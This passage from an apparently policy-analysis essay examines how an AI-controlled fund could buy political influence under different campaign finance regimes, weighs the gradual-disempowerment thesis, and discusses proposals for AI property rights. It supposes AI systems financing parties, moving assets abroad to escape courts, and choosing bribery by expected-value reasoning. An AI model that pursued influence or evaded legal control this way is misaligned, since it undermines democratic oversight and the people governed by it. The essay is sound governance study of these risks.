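| Britain, 2026 | Any amount to a party | About £762,000 in the year before an election |
| Canada, 2026 (Canadian dollars) | $1,775 a year to each party | $602,700 during a campaign like that of 2025 |
| United States, 2026 | $44,300 a year to a national party's general account | No limit |
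| Russia, 1996 | $577 to a candidate, on paper | No limit through a separate organisation |

In Britain, the fund could cover a party's entire spending limit for the year before a general election with about half of 1 per cent of its money. It could pay for staff, data and advertising in earlier years too. The party would then depend on the AI system's continued approval, much as Reform UK now depends on two men. The fund could also finance new parties, each with its own spending limit. Ten parties standing in every seat could spend £351 million between them, although they would compete for the same votes.

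In Canada, the fund could give a party almost nothing. It could advertise heavily through third parties between elections, and its AI system could try to persuade other people to donate. If they did, parties could spend as much as they liked outside the campaign period, but they would depend on thousands of donors who could stop giving.

In the United States, the fund could spend two and a half times as much as all outside groups combined in the 2026 elections. Split evenly among the 435 House seats, it would come to $23 million per seat, slightly more than the AI industry's two networks spent on Alex Bores's primary. That contest suggests that such sums can backfire. A single company or person could lawfully spend the whole fund, so the main protections would be voters' reactions, independent journalism and the number of people who must agree to pass a law.

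A $10 billion fund could have bought about half the Russian stock market in the mid-1990s. It could have covered the highest estimate of Yeltsin's campaign costs, bought all the shares in the loans-for-shares auctions at market value, and still had about $6 billion left for television channels and officials. Keeping these assets would have been much harder than buying them. Although the police couldn't have arrested the AI system, they could have arrested the owner, as they did Gusinsky, and made the owner sign everything away. An AI system that foresaw this would have moved the money to a country with better courts.

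A country would be stricter than either Canada or Britain if it combined Canada's limit on donations with Britain's limit on third parties and applied its spending limits all the time. But its courts would have to make sure the limits still left room for genuine campaigns.

### Would the institutions themselves last?

All of this assumes that legislatures, courts and regulators keep working roughly as they do now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they might not. States treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to voters, even if elections continued. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens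 more easily than states that depend on taxing them.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions would keep each other in check. A company can use its wealth to influence the state that regulates it, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem from one to the other. If a government taxed AI-generated wealth and paid citizens an income from it, people would be less poor, but they would depend on a state that depended on the AI economy.

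A serious objection to relying on campaign finance law is that a spending limit works only if the government is willing to enforce it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI-held wealth may not want to offend whoever controls that wealth. The argument fits Russia, where oil and gas revenue helped the president govern without the oligarchs' support, and eventually without much public consent.

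It is less convincing as a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. People may also resist. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in 2026, and Ukrainians protested in wartime to protect two anti-corruption agencies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that protest works only while a state needs its people. If so, legislatures have another reason to act early, while voters can still make them enforce the rules.

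### Should AI systems have a lawful stake?

Salib and Goldstein favour giving very capable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, because they think this would make humans safer. If humans can switch off or reprogram an AI system at any time, and it has aims of its own, each side may gain by attacking first. Trade gives both a reason to keep the peace. In one example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better by splitting everything peacefully.

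These rights would let AI systems build up wealth in their own names, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the systems could use it to buy influence. They suggest that the law could stop recognising an AI system's property if the system used its resources to become more able to harm people. They take no firm view on political rights, but observe that foreign companies and non-citizens trade successfully in countries where they can't vote. Lawmakers could therefore let AI systems own property and still bar them from funding politics.

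Property rights might even make such a ban easier to enforce, because a court could take a recognised fortune from an AI system that broke it, while a system that owns nothing has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. Limiting those rights would make it easier to find out who controls a campaign.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests bringing AI systems into the legal system as an alternative to controlling them. The idea of giving AI systems a lawful stake leads to the objection that strict political finance rules, by closing lawful routes to influence, make unlawful ones relatively more attractive. Suppose lawful lobbying would bring an AI system a net gain of 4 million. Bribery would bring 8 million, but the risk of losing assets reduces its expected gain by 5 million, to 3 million. The system would choose lobbying,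 but if the law banned lobbying, it would choose bribery over doing nothing.

In the example, if better enforcement raised the expected loss from bribery to 9 million, the system would do neither. Bribery also needs people to take the money, and they can still report the offer or go to prison for accepting it. Closing a lawful route is therefore risky where courts are weak, as in 1990s Russia, but much safer where they are strong. A legislature could also reduce the temptation to bribe by leaving some cheap, visible routes open. It might let an AI system send a committee a written argument, clearly labelled as its own, but ban it from paying for anyone's campaign.
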